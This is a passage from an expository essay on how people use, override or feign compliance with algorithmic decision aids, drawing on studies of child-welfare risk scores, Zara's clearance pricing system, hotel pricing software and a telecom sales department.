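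| Simulated experts | Trained on recorded outcomes | Trained on mixed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate for most patients, random for the rest | 0.796 | 0.858 |
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All of them turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| All of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method withstands a bias that is common but not absolute. If experts turn away 80% of the women who need priority, their decisions are too unpredictable to pass the 95% test, so those cases mostly keep their recorded outcomes. But if all the experts turn away every woman, their decisions pass every test for expert agreement, and the labels include the prejudice.

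The researchers suggest checking how much the new labels change the gap in the model's selection rates between groups, as a warning sign. The gap between women and men changed by 59 percentage points in the last simulation, and by 10 and 19 points in the two before it. A large change doesn't prove bias, because it may correct an old unfairness, as replacing cost with illness did for the health-care score.

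Both sets of labels also keep the agency focused on risk. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months at a Midwestern child-welfare agency, attending 55 meetings and interviewing 20 people. They argue that tools should also build on a family's strengths, and that a tool will be accepted only if caseworkers and managers both trust the outcome it predicts. Past screening decisions contain little about strengths, so a tool trained on mixed labels would still not build on them.

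### What caseworkers did with the scores in Douglas County

Screeners can also correct for a faulty objective in individual cases by setting the score aside when they know better. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers review reports together. Researchers recorded 52 meetings during a randomised trial of a tool that also predicts removal on a scale of 1 to 20. The 41 usable recordings cover 207 referrals, and only some of the teams had access to the score.

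The county told teams to discuss the report first, reach an assessment, then open the score and take it into account. When the score matched their assessment, they noted it and moved on. In the transcripts, no one questioned a score that agreed with the team.

Teams disregarded scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant, and another described middling scores as useless. The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, but teams discussed only the score. This probably made middling scores seem less informative than they were. The scale ranks children, so its middle doesn't correspond to a 50% chance of removal. Children scoring below 9 had less than a 5% chance, and even those scoring 20 had only a 35% chance. A team could have agreed on a percentage above which it would lean towards a visit,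 but none did.

Teams paid most attention to scores that differed from their own judgment, and usually found reasons to discount them. They argued that the tool gave too much weight to the past, exaggerated risk factors such as alcohol, or lacked context. Some of these arguments were sound. One team screened out a child with a score of 19 because the concerns were old and the agency had already investigated them. Another thought that a low score had missed a family's recent troubles, which was plausible because the tool did not use the current report. But caseworkers also mistakenly expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, though the tool did not use those either.

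Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider unexplained cuts on a child. In the other, which involved alleged sexual abuse, a score of 20 prompted a caseworker to alert colleagues who already had an open case on the same child.

Across the referrals, the researchers found no significant association between the score and the decision to investigate (coefficient −0.02 per point, standard error 0.04). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 95% confidence interval is compatible with the odds of an investigation rising by almost 80% over ten points of the scale or falling by more than 60%. The transcripts are better evidence, although they come from the tool's early days and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them.

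### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The transcripts show how caseworkers justified setting a score aside, but not whether the child was better off. A fault that made the Allegheny tool display some miscalculated scores allowed a partial check on their judgement. An earlier analysis, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after the county introduced it. However, screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong.

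The screeners therefore considered the scores but did not follow them automatically. They could see many of the records behind each score and had heard about the call, so they had some way to notice a score that didn't fit. Although they were less likely to follow a wrong score, they may still have followed many, and someone without those records might have followed more. The same analysis found smaller racial and socioeconomic disparities in the screeners' decisions than the algorithm alone would have produced.

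### A trial that measured harm to children

The county's own *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) relied on methods such as comparing trends over time, which cannot fully separate the tool's effect from other changes. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties. From November 2020 to March 2022, that county randomly assigned households to have their scores shown or withheld. Teams of about five caseworkers heard the allegation read aloud, looked up the score if it was available, then deliberated until they agreed.

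The researchers measured harm through statewide hospital records, which neither the caseworkers nor the tool could influence directly. They built one index from six kinds of visit, including injuries, avoidable emergencies and exposure to drugs or alcohol. Showing the score lowered this index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). For comparison, children the agency removed during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than the others. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from 0.17 per child to about 0.13.

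These results are promising but not overwhelming. The main result is only just statistically significant by the usual standard. All six kinds of visit fell, but none of the falls is significant on its own. The researchers specified the six kinds in advance, but not the method for combining them. An earlier abstract by Grimon and Mills reported a 29% fall in injury admissions, so the estimate has changed between drafts. They have also withdrawn a claim that the score significantly reduced differences in harm between groups, after tracing it to an error in their use of statistical software.

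Some other explanations look unlikely. Hospital visits for less urgent problems did not fall significantly, so families had probably not stopped seeking care. For 11% of the children assigned to have a score, a temporary fault hid it when teams tried to look it up. Those children did no better than children whose scores the county withheld.

The number of investigations did not rise. More surprisingly, teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often than low-scoring ones, whether or not they had the score. This can be sensible because state law requires a visit for some allegations even if the family has no history, and the agency had already investigated 30% of the children with the highest score within the previous year.

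Teams with access to the score nevertheless chose different children. The children they screened out later came to less harm than those screened out by teams without the score. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations and fell just short of statistical significance. When teams had the score, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% when teams did not. Teams with the score also referred somewhat more often in their notes to siblings, custody and changes in the family's situation. The benefit was concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

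Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation. Teams may also have considered how much good a visit would do, as a screener choosing between Ana and Ben should. The researchers can't rule out the simpler explanation that seeing any number reminded people to think about the family's past.

The score may also have reduced unnecessary investigations. Among children with below-median scores, Black children were 60 percentage points more likely than others to be investigated when teams had no score, but about equally likely when teams had one. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

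### Whether ignoring a score means symbolic adoption

An auditor who looked only at the scores and decisions from the Colorado trial would probably have concluded, wrongly, that the county had adopted the tool without using it. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 100 reported children have high scores and 50 have low scores, and 10 in each group are in danger. Without the score, a team investigates 15 children from each group and finds 4 in danger in each. With the score, the team still investigates 15 from each group but finds 7 in danger in each. The team investigates 30% of each group either way, so its decisions don't correlate with the score, even though seeing the score raised the number of endangered children it reached from 8 to 14.

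In the real trial, the researchers discovered the score's effect only because the county had withheld some scores at random and they had followed the children afterwards.

Douglas County is harder to classify. Its teams consulted the score after reaching a view and then explained it away, which looks like symbolic compliance, one of the ways Eiermann and colleagues say officials can respond to such tools. But they found no principled resistance, and teams did engage with extreme scores. They also report that in the wider trial, access to the score made caseworkers slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. The timing may have mattered, since Douglas County's teams saw the score when they already had an assessment to defend, whereas teams in the larger county saw it before they deliberated.

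People who depart from a score are not always using expertise to fill a gap in the algorithm's objective. If they examine only the scores they disagree with, they will find faults in those and miss the faults in the rest.

In a third county, the score did shift decisions in line with predicted risk. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

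That is more conventional evidence of use, but it is harder to interpret as a benefit to children. Further reports depend on who sees a child and chooses to call, and foster care changes who sees the child. Grimon and Mills consider counts of further reports a noisy measure, and in their trial harm recorded by hospitals fell without a detectable change in further reports. If a score that predicts removal also leads to more removals, it will look more accurate for that reason alone, and a model retrained on the new records will learn from decisions that the old one influenced.

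An agency that worries about selective use could require a visit above a certain score. Grimon and Mills estimate that this would probably have prevented less harm and treated groups less fairly than leaving the decision to caseworkers who could see the score. The law did not allow them to test decisions by the algorithm alone, so the comparison rests on statistical estimates. Still, it suggests that a county should find out why its staff pass over high-scoring families before forbidding it.

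## Zara's clearance prices: managers who wanted something other than the system did

At Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, managers who overrode a pricing system were often pursuing a goal that their employer had tried to replace. The child-welfare teams who explained away a risk score, by contrast, shared the county's goal of protecting children. Zara ends each season with a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks. One manager per country, helped by a small committee, revises the prices, usually once a week. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied what these managers did when software began to recommend the prices.

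### Selling everything or earning the most

Before the software arrived, managers worked from weekly reports on stock and sales. The reports included the rotation, which is the remaining stock divided by current weekly sales, to predict how many weeks the stock would last. Managers usually cut the price if the stock would outlast the sale. They generally aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock by the end.

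She also cut prices to save herself work. Under Zara's rules, a clearance price could not go back up, and products in the same group that had reached the same price had to be priced together for the rest of the sale. Each time she cut one price to match another in the group, she had one fewer to set, and she had hundreds to set every week.

The system Zara adopted in 2008 forecast demand and searched for the prices that would bring in the most revenue over the whole sale. Those prices can leave clothes unsold. In an invented example, a shop has 100 coats and two weeks left in the sale. The coats are priced at €40, and 40 sold last week. The manager can keep that price or cut it to €30 or €20. In the first week she would sell 40 coats at €40, 50 at €30 or 65 at €20. In the second week, when fewer customers come, she would sell 15, 25 or 35 at the same prices.

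| Price in week 1 | Price in week 2 | Coats sold | Coats left | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €40 | €40 | 55 | 45 | €2,200 |
| €40 | €30 | 65 | 35 | **€2,350** |
| €40 | €20 | 75 | 25 | €2,300 |
| €30 | €30 | 75 | 25 | €2,250 |
| €30 | €20 | 85 | 15 | €2,200 |
| €20 | €20 | **100** | 0 | €2,000 |

The shop would earn the most by keeping the price at €40 for a week and then cutting it to €30. Under the manager's rule, she should cut the price now, because 100 coats selling at 40 a week will last two and a half weeks, which is too long. The only plan that sells at least 90 coats starts at €20, and it earns €350 less.

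In these figures, an unsold coat costs the firm nothing. If each one cost €6 to store or dispose of, the best plan would still keep the price at €40 in the first week but cut it to €20 in the second. A first-week cut pays only if the cost is above €10 a coat, and selling every coat pays only if the cost is above about €13.

### What the managers did

A pilot of the pricing system in two countries in 2008 raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara paid its managers in proportion to the revenue they generated, so it expected them to follow the system's recommendations voluntarily. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers had to use the system but could change any price. In other countries, franchisees ran the stores, and their managers could ignore the system.

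Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had records of 374,366 pricing decisions on women's clothes from seven sales between winter 2010 and winter 2013. Their main analysis used the winter 2010 sale, which covered 56 countries, because Zara had not yet changed what the system displayed.

| Manager's price | Zara's own stores | Franchises |
|---|---|---|
| Same as recommended | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Lower | 22.6% | 38.5% |
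| Higher | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Managers often cut prices that the system recommended leaving alone. The median weekly markdown recommended by the system was zero, while the median chosen by managers was about 20%.

The researchers argue that managers were still following their old rule. In both kinds of country, managers were more likely to override the system when stock was going to last longer, and when they did, they tended to merge more prices than it recommended. Managers of Zara's own stores overrode it more often when they had more prices to set, which is consistent with merging prices to save work. Franchise managers overrode it slightly less often in those cases, perhaps because they preferred to leave the harder problems to the software.

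The old rule is probably only part of the explanation. Each extra week of stock raised the chance of an override by about one percentage point, from a base of 39% at Zara's own stores and 54% at franchises. About two in five overrides at Zara's own stores set a higher price than the system recommended, which a wish to clear stock can't easily explain. Some managers may have known about a local holiday or a trend that the forecast missed. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove from such records which habit of mind caused a decision.

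### Two changes to the screen

The new system's screen looked much like the old reports and prominently displayed stock and run-out times. So in summer 2011 Zara added a measure of what the system was maximising, the revenue so far divided by the value of the initial stock at full price. The measure had no significant effect on how often managers followed the recommendations. A manager who saw a figure of 43, for example, would learn little from it without knowing whether 43 was good.

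A year later Zara put the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year beside it. Adherence at franchises then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to Zara's own stores. It rose most, by 15 points, among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the system least, and fell by almost 5 among the quarter who had followed it most. Regression to the mean may explain part of that pattern, since people with unusually low or high figures in one period tend to be closer to average in the next, but it can't explain the average rise.

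The evidence is only suggestive, because Zara changed the screen for everyone at once. The researchers used managers of Zara's own stores as the comparison group, but those managers had helped design the changes and may have responded to them too. If they did, the true effect was larger than the estimate. Revenue relative to stock was also higher in 2013 than in 2010, although many other things could have changed in three years. IESE Business School's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) reports that managers who more often departed from the advice earned less revenue. This is a correlation, and managers in weak markets may have had more unsold stock and more reason to cut prices.

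Even after both changes, managers followed the system less than 70% of the time on average. They overrode it openly, unlike the telecom sales staff who pretended to follow their model.

### Overrides at other retailers

High override rates also occur outside Zara. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite a consumer electronics company from Fisher and Raman's book *The New Science of Retailing* (2010). A year after the company gave its experts a system for managing stock, the experts were overriding more than 80% of the system's recommendations. Fisher and Raman blame the company for focusing on the technical side and neglecting how managers behave. They may be right, but the override rate doesn't show whether the experts or the system made better decisions.

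A field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car-parts retailer measured how overriding the software affected profitability. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) reports that merchants overrode 71.24% of recommendations and that profitability fell by 5.77% on average. Overrides raised profitability for products with growing sales, where the software had little history to draw on, and lowered it for products in decline. At the American car-parts chain mentioned earlier, by contrast, staff who adjusted the forecasts raised profits on average.

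### Hotel managers and an adviser that exaggerates

People can also disagree with a system because acting on its advice takes effort. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, examined millions of price recommendations that an outside company made to nine hotels. Both the company and the hotels wanted higher profits. But the software could revise a price without effort, while a manager had to think about it and often go through several screens. Managers changed the price for a given room and arrival date about once a month, while the software changed its recommendation four times as often.

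This gives the company a reason to exaggerate. If the best price has risen by €10, the manager may not bother to act, but a recommended rise of €12 might get her attention. Garcia and colleagues built a model of this conflict and estimated that the recommendations overstated the software's information about price changes by a factor of about 1.2, ranging from 1.05 to 1.5 across the hotels. They inferred this partly from the managers' apparent distrust, and did not observe the exaggeration directly. When managers typed in their own price, it moved by only 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation.

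When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation 84% of the time, and 95% of the time when the recommended change was more than 10% of the current price. In the researchers' model, a large recommended change is enough to make a busy manager act, but she may still be too busy to work out her own price, so she copies the recommended one.

Garcia and colleagues estimate that the managers' decisions reduced the losses from wrong prices by only 1 to 2% compared with never changing a price. Letting the software set prices would have reduced them by 4 to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of that gain would have come from changing prices more often. The managers had potentially very precise information of their own but rarely used it.

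### The best advice for someone who may not take it

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet ask what a system should recommend if people will follow it only some of the time. They define the adherence level θ (theta), a number from 0 to 1, as the probability that a person follows the recommendation instead of her usual practice. What she actually does is then a mixture:

actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual policy

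A policy here means a rule that gives an action for every situation, including situations the person rarely meets.

A different manager has the same 100 coats to sell. Left alone, she cuts the price to €30 in the first week and €20 in the second, and earns €2,200. But if 60 coats are left in the final week, she panics and sells them all at €5, for €300. The best plan is still to charge €40 and then €30. Suppose θ is 0.5, so each week she is as likely to follow the recommendation as not.

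If the system recommends €40 in the first week, the manager agrees half the time and takes in €1,600. In the second week she is equally likely to follow the advice and take in €750 or to panic and take in €300, so her two-week average is €2,125. The other half of the time, she cuts the price to €30 at once and takes in €1,500, followed by either €750 or €700, for an average of €2,225. The €40 recommendation therefore brings in €2,175 on average. If the system instead recommends €30 from the start, which she would have chosen anyway, she always charges €30 and takes in €2,225 on average.

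So when the system's plans are only advice, the best plan earns €25 less than having no system, while a plan that looks worse earns €25 more. In this example, the system should recommend €40 only if θ is above 0.75.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that this can happen at any adherence level between 0 and 1, and that the loss can be arbitrarily large. A recommendation computed for the right θ never does worse than the usual practice. The problem arises because an early decision determines which situation the person faces next. If decisions don't affect later situations, as when unrelated patients arrive one after another, partial adherence doesn't change the best advice. In their simulation of machine maintenance, ignoring adherence reduced the return by up to 13% of what was achievable.

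To use the method, a designer has to know the usual practice and have some idea of θ. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that if θ is uncertain, the designer can protect against the worst case by planning for its lowest plausible value. But θ is not the agreement rate in the company's records, because people often would have made the recommended choice without the advice. If a manager's price matches the system's in 61 of 100 decisions, but she would have chosen the same price anyway in 50, she followed the system in only 11 of the other 50, so her θ is 0.22.

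A designer could go further and distort the advice to get the decision she wants. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, describe an overly cautious loan manager who treats an 80% chance of repayment as if it were 67%. If the software reports 94%, he will act as if the chance were 80%. This works as long as he doesn't notice. Their model predicts that once he knows the software adjusts its figures to serve another goal, it can credibly give him only a range that contains the ideal decision. He then has less information than an undistorted figure would have given him, which seems a good reason not to distort the advice.

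### When to leave the decision to someone with other preferences

A firm that distrusts its managers' goals could take the decision away from them, but it would lose what they know. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, works out when it should do so. The model has two possible states of the world and two possible actions. The firm and the manager both see an algorithm's prediction, and the manager also has private information. Each knows what the other prefers, and the firm cannot tie the manager's pay to the result. After seeing the prediction, the firm either acts on it or lets the manager decide.

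Suppose demand for a coat is either weak or strong. The firm would cut the price if the chance of weak demand were above 60%, but the manager would cut it above 30%, so they disagree between 30% and 60%. The algorithm estimates the chance at 50%. If the manager's own information will move that estimate to either 20% or 70%, the firm should let him decide, because it would agree with him in both cases. If his information will move it only to 45% or 55%, the firm should decide for itself, because he would cut the price in both cases and the firm would not.

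Xu proves that, in general, delegating is strictly better for the firm only if the manager's information could lead him to either action and the firm would choose the same action if it knew what he knew. Always requiring a human to make the final decision therefore makes some decisions worse.

A more informative algorithm can also do harm. Suppose a better algorithm predicts 35% for some of the coats that used to get 50%. With the same private information as before, the manager now puts the chance at about 12% or 56%. At 56% he would cut the price against the firm's wishes, so the firm may have to decide without him. It can then lose more from not having his information than it gains from the better prediction. Xu finds that for some problems the best algorithm reveals as much as possible about one state and withholds information about the other.

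Zara does not fit the model neatly, because it paid managers according to revenue. It also left every decision to them, whatever the forecast, and Xu's result is a reason to avoid blanket rules like that.

An algorithm whose preferences differ from those of the person it advises can sometimes help that person choose better. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that draws up a shortlist for someone who makes mistakes about her own preferences. In the paper's example, a woman chooses between three driving routes. Only the first is any good to her, but one time in ten she mistakes the second for it. An algorithm that shared her ranking would list the first and second routes, and she would still be wrong 10% of the time. An algorithm with a different ranking might list the first and third, which she never confuses, so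 she would always choose correctly.

This holds only if the algorithm's list includes her best option and leaves out the one that tempts her. If it dropped the first route, she would be worse off than with no help. The result also concerns shortlists, whereas Zara's managers saw a single recommended price and could replace it with almost any other. Still, the result is a reason to compare how well people do with and without a system, because a system that ranks options as they do may repeat their mistakes.

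### Accepting a model that nobody can inspect

Companies often hope people will trust a system more if they can see how it works. DeStefano, Kellogg, Menietti and Vendraminelli tested this at Tapestry, the American owner of Coach and Kate Spade, where employees called allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. Brown describes the study in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management. For half the decisions, allocators saw recommendations from a simple rule, a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, they saw recommendations from a machine-learning model they could not readily interpret, which used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

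Allocators accepted the second model's advice more often than the simple rule's. When the simple rule produced a surprising number, they could look at the inputs and make up a story about why it was wrong, and then they overruled it. They were apparently overconfident about what they understood. Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the simple rule led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

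The comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing inside a model on trust. Allocators also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning model, and the researchers attribute its acceptance to this knowledge combined with the allocators' inability to see inside it. The models also used different data, and allocators may have had more reason to correct the rule because it ignored holidays.

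Higher acceptance is also a poor measure of how well people used the advice. Allocators accepted the machine-learning model's recommendations partly because they had no way to question them, and they would have been just as unable to question bad ones. People who accept everything will do well until the model fails, so revenue under a good model is little evidence of how allocators would handle bad recommendations.

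A clearer screen raised adherence at Zara, which only appears to contradict the Tapestry result. The screen made the *goal* easier to understand by showing managers how their revenue compared with last year's, while Tapestry's simple rule exposed the *method*, which allocators could then dispute. A firm could reasonably clarify the goal and still worry about exposing the method.

### Whose goal deserved to prevail?

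At Zara, the firm's goal was better justified than the managers', mainly because the managers seem to have sold off stock out of habit rather than conviction. Zara paid them for revenue, so they lost money too when early markdowns reduced it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca conclude that the system's objective did not conflict with the managers' costs or incentives, and that Zara only had to change what it showed them.

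That conclusion is a little hasty. The objective gave no weight to managers' time, and merging prices saved them a good deal of it. A franchise is also a separate company. If it had to pay to store or dispose of unsold clothes, its managers had a reason to cut prices that was not reflected in revenue, and franchise managers did go below the recommended price most often. The pilot's 5.8% gain in clearance revenue didn't account for such costs either.

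Zara could have settled much of this disagreement by asking managers how much an unsold coat costs them. In the invented example, a cost of €2 would leave the system's plan unchanged, while a cost of €15 would justify selling everything. If the cost is real, Zara should add it to the objective function, which would change the recommendations for every manager. If nobody can identify such a cost, managers have little reason to give up the revenue.

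The hotel managers' reluctance deserves more sympathy, because the time they spend on prices is a loss to the hotel as well as to them. Automation saves that time but discards whatever the manager knows. Garcia and colleagues mention a compromise that some pricing companies offer, in which the software changes prices by itself within an agreed range and a person has to approve anything outside it. The manager would then see mostly large changes, the kind that managers in the study were most likely to copy.

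## A telecom sales department that pretended to follow the model

Zara's managers changed recommended prices openly, so the company could count the overrides and see where people and software disagreed. At a large telecommunications company, sales staff who disliked a predictive model hid their disagreement and pretended to comply. According to *Make Way for the Algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2021), this pretence unintentionally led to the model's full adoption, which the staff were trying to avoid. Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling would instead suggest that a show of compliance protects daily work from change.

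### How the account managers sold

The research is part of a long study of the company's corporate sales department. Pachidi's doctoral thesis, *Crunching the numbers* (2016), describes the whole study. *Playing the Numbers Game* (Pachidi, Huysman and Berends, 2016) covers another part of it and explains the sales work in detail, calling the company TelCo. For that paper, the researchers followed the department for 24 months, recorded 77 interviews, spent 85 hours watching people work and collected 66 documents. The 2021 article probably draws on much of the same fieldwork.

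TelCo's account managers looked after business customers. Those who served large companies had 15 to 20 customers each, while those who served small and medium-sized ones worked in pairs, each pair sharing 250 to 300 customers. They maintained existing contracts and looked for new opportunities, which they passed to specialists who prepared the offer and closed the deal. Account managers who reached the year's sales targets earned a bonus.

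An important part of an account manager's job was "farming", which meant getting to know her contacts at each customer, perhaps going to football matches with them, and keeping up with their businesses, expecting that some of this would eventually lead to orders. She might hear months ahead that a firm was going to open another office and would need telephone lines.

### Two ideas of how to know a customer

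The analysts who introduced the model wanted sales decisions to follow its predictions, which were based on large datasets. Account managers believed that good selling required a deep understanding of each customer, which they could get only through personal contact and a strong relationship. Pachidi and colleagues describe this conflict as one between two "regimes of knowing". A regime of knowing guides what people consider worth knowing, how they should find it out and who has the authority to decide.

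An earlier conference paper, *What Happens When Analytics Lands in the Organization?* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues), calls the account managers' approach heuristic and intuitive, and the analysts' approach algorithmic. *Addressing the knowledge gap between business managers and data scientists* (Pachidi and Huysman, 2024) reports that the two groups could not combine their methods. Presumably both wanted the company to sell more, so they disagreed mainly about what counted as evidence. At Zara, by contrast, the managers had a different goal from the one the pricing system was built to optimise.

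The account managers had a point. Using a hypothetical telecoms company, Pachidi and Huysman (2018), in *Organizational intelligence in the digital age*, observe that algorithms often miss the personal relationship between an account manager and a customer, which is an important source of information about what the customer will do. They also say that analysing the data could give account managers a more complete view of their customers. This would matter most to the pairs with up to 300 customers. A pair that spoke to four customers a day would need 15 weeks to reach all 300, and a model might identify a customer who was about to leave well before then. Someone with 15 large customers would gain less.

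### Practice with an earlier system

The staff were already used to entering whatever kept their superiors satisfied. TelCo used a customer relationship management (CRM) system, a shared database of customers, contracts and expected sales. Account managers were supposed to have a lead, meaning a customer interested in an offer, for every product group with every customer, and a report listed the gaps. If a customer had no interest, an account manager could remove the gap from the report by entering a fake lead worth one euro.

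They also understated real opportunities. To forecast revenue, the system multiplied the value of each possible deal by a percentage that depended on its stage, such as 40% for a lead. A €1 million lead added €400,000 to the forecast if entered at its true value, but only €40,000 if entered at €100,000. The lower figure kept away specialists who wanted a share of the deal, and made the account manager less likely to get a higher target or lose the customer to the team for large companies. She could restore the true value later without leaving a trace.

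Some staff kept accurate records in their own spreadsheets. A manager of sales intelligence told the researchers that salespeople and their sales managers discussed the real data with each other but put other data into the system "so that those jerks from the headquarters won't bother me".

These tricks seem to have worked, which may have led account managers to think that pretending to follow a model would be just as safe. The tricks also filled the database with errors that any model trained on it would learn. Invoices were much harder to distort.

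### How each pretence supported the other

The account managers pretended to go along with the suggested changes while avoiding real change, which Pachidi and colleagues call symbolic conformity. The analysts engaged in symbolic advocacy by presenting the positive side of the technology. An analyst can do this without saying anything false, for example by describing five successes and leaving out the failures.

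The central finding is that account managers' conformity enabled analysts to advocate for the model, and this advocacy reinforced the conformity, in repeated cycles. A likely sequence starts with account managers appearing to use the predictions. Analysts can then present the model as accepted and credit it with the sales that follow. Their reports make it harder for an account manager to refuse openly, because she would seem to be rejecting something that works for her colleagues. She pretends to use the model too, which gives the analysts more apparent use to report.

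Senior managers who rely on these reports see a model that staff accept and that seems to produce sales. They hear little about the staff's doubts, because staff who have doubts hide them. Reorganising the department around the model then looks like a small step to senior managers, although it is a radical one for the account managers. In the case Pachidi and colleagues studied, the department switched from relying on personal knowledge of customers to relying on the model's predictions.

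### What a false record does to the comparison

An invented example shows how pretending to use a poor model can make it look good. Account managers call 200 customers in a quarter. When they choose the customers themselves, 30% of calls lead to a sale, compared with only 15% when they use the model's list. They dislike the list and use it for only 20 calls, but they record all 200 as following it.

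| Record | Calls credited to the model | Sales from those calls | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| False | 200 | 57 | 28.5% |

An accurate record would also have shown 54 sales from the 180 calls that the account managers chose themselves. The false record makes the list appear to do almost as well as the account managers did before it was introduced. Senior managers may reasonably conclude that the company can do without the visits and football matches. If they then require everyone to follow the list, sales fall from 57 to 30.

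In general, if staff really follow the model in a share u of the calls they credit to it, the recorded success rate is

recorded rate = u × (model's success rate) + (1 − u) × (staff's own success rate)

When u is small, the record mostly measures the staff's own skill. If the model is worse than the staff, it looks better the less they use it. The same error can also hide how good a model is. If 40% of calls from the list had succeeded, the false record would have shown 31%, and managers would have seen little reason to change anything.

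The company could expose the error by withholding the list from some teams at random, as in the Colorado trial of child-welfare scores, because those teams would sell about as much as the others.

Organisation theorists call this kind of mistake superstitious learning. Pachidi and Huysman's 2018 chapter uses James March and Johan Olsen's 1975 model, in which people's beliefs shape their actions, their actions shape what the organisation does, customers and others respond, and the responses change people's beliefs. Superstitious learning is one of the ways this cycle can break down, and it happens when people misjudge what caused the response. In the example, managers credit the list when customers buy because of a relationship.

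### A sales unit where pretending worked

False records can also protect the way people already work. In *The Sociomateriality of IT Surveillance*, Vieira da Cunha and Carugati (2011) report a 15-month study of a new desk-based sales unit at a telecommunications company they call M-Tel. The study included 55 interviews. Each salesperson had to record 35 customer calls and $7,000 of sales a week in Siebel, a CRM system.

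Most of the salespeople had little experience and struggled to sell even simple products, so their immediate managers told them to handle faults and service requests from customers, so that customers would come to them with orders too. The salespeople then recorded these orders as sales. One man logged a 15-minute call about a fault in the lines to 37 stores as a "call to discuss upgrade of several private circuits". Others reported calls that never took place, and one woman admitted that most of the customers in her entries were "not real people".

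By the end of the first year, every team had reported sales that matched or exceeded its target, although each salesperson had actually made only a few sales. Staff continued the service work using notepads and piles of printed emails, which senior managers did not see.

The false entries at M-Tel made the salespeople look successful, so senior managers who believed the entries had a reason to leave the unit alone. False reports of following a model make the model look successful instead. TelCo's one-euro leads and understated deals were also safer than such reports, because they did not make any rival way of selling look successful.

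M-Tel's immediate managers also benefited from the false records because they had targets to meet. One emailed his team asking them to call in favours and "get the deals closed in Siebel". In the other company, the analysts wanted people to know that staff were using the model. Pretending to use a system therefore seems most dangerous to the old practice when it makes an alternative look successful and somebody wants to promote that alternative.

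Vieira da Cunha and Carugati's study is limited evidence that pretending is safe. It covers only the unit's first 15 months, and senior managers used the reported figures to justify company policy, so the false entries could have had consequences later. The system in the study also recorded sales work rather than predicting which customers would buy.

Adoption without use can last without such elaborate deception. *Human Resource Analytics and HR Practice*, a doctoral thesis on data analysis in personnel management, describes analytics in the field as having symbolic legitimacy but only a loose connection to everyday practice. It finds that the gap between formal adoption and substantive use often persists. This is closer to what Meyer and Rowan described, and it is evidence against treating the telecom case as typical.

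### How far one case can carry the claim

A long ethnography is a good way to study pretence, because people may admit to a researcher what they hide from their employer. A survey of how often staff used the model would have been much less informative, since they might have given the same false answers they gave their managers. The case is therefore fairly strong evidence that pretending to comply can help bring about the change people are trying to avoid.

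This case cannot show how often such pretence happens, or what would have happened if the account managers had objected openly. Senior managers may already have been determined to adopt the model, and the pretence may only have made adoption easier. Knowing when they committed to the model, and what evidence they had at the time, would help show whether the pretence influenced their decision. A comparison with a similar department whose staff openly refused to use the model would help more.

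Evidence about senior managers may be the weakest part of the case. For their 2016 paper, Pachidi and colleagues interviewed TelCo's directors only twice. Confidentiality also kept them from joining customer visits, so they relied on the account managers' descriptions of them. If the 2021 article rests on the same interviews, its account of how staff behaved is better supported than any explanation of why directors acted as they did. The 2024 chapter appears to concern the same department, so it is not an independent check.

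The finding also doesn't show whether the change was good. The account managers had bonuses to protect as well as expertise, and the model may have done better than they did with customers they rarely spoke to. But if the change was a mistake, it would have been hard to reverse. Pachidi and Huysman warn in their 2018 chapter that people who have to act on analytics alone may stop learning from direct experience. If sales later fell, the company would have fewer people who knew the customers well enough to explain why.

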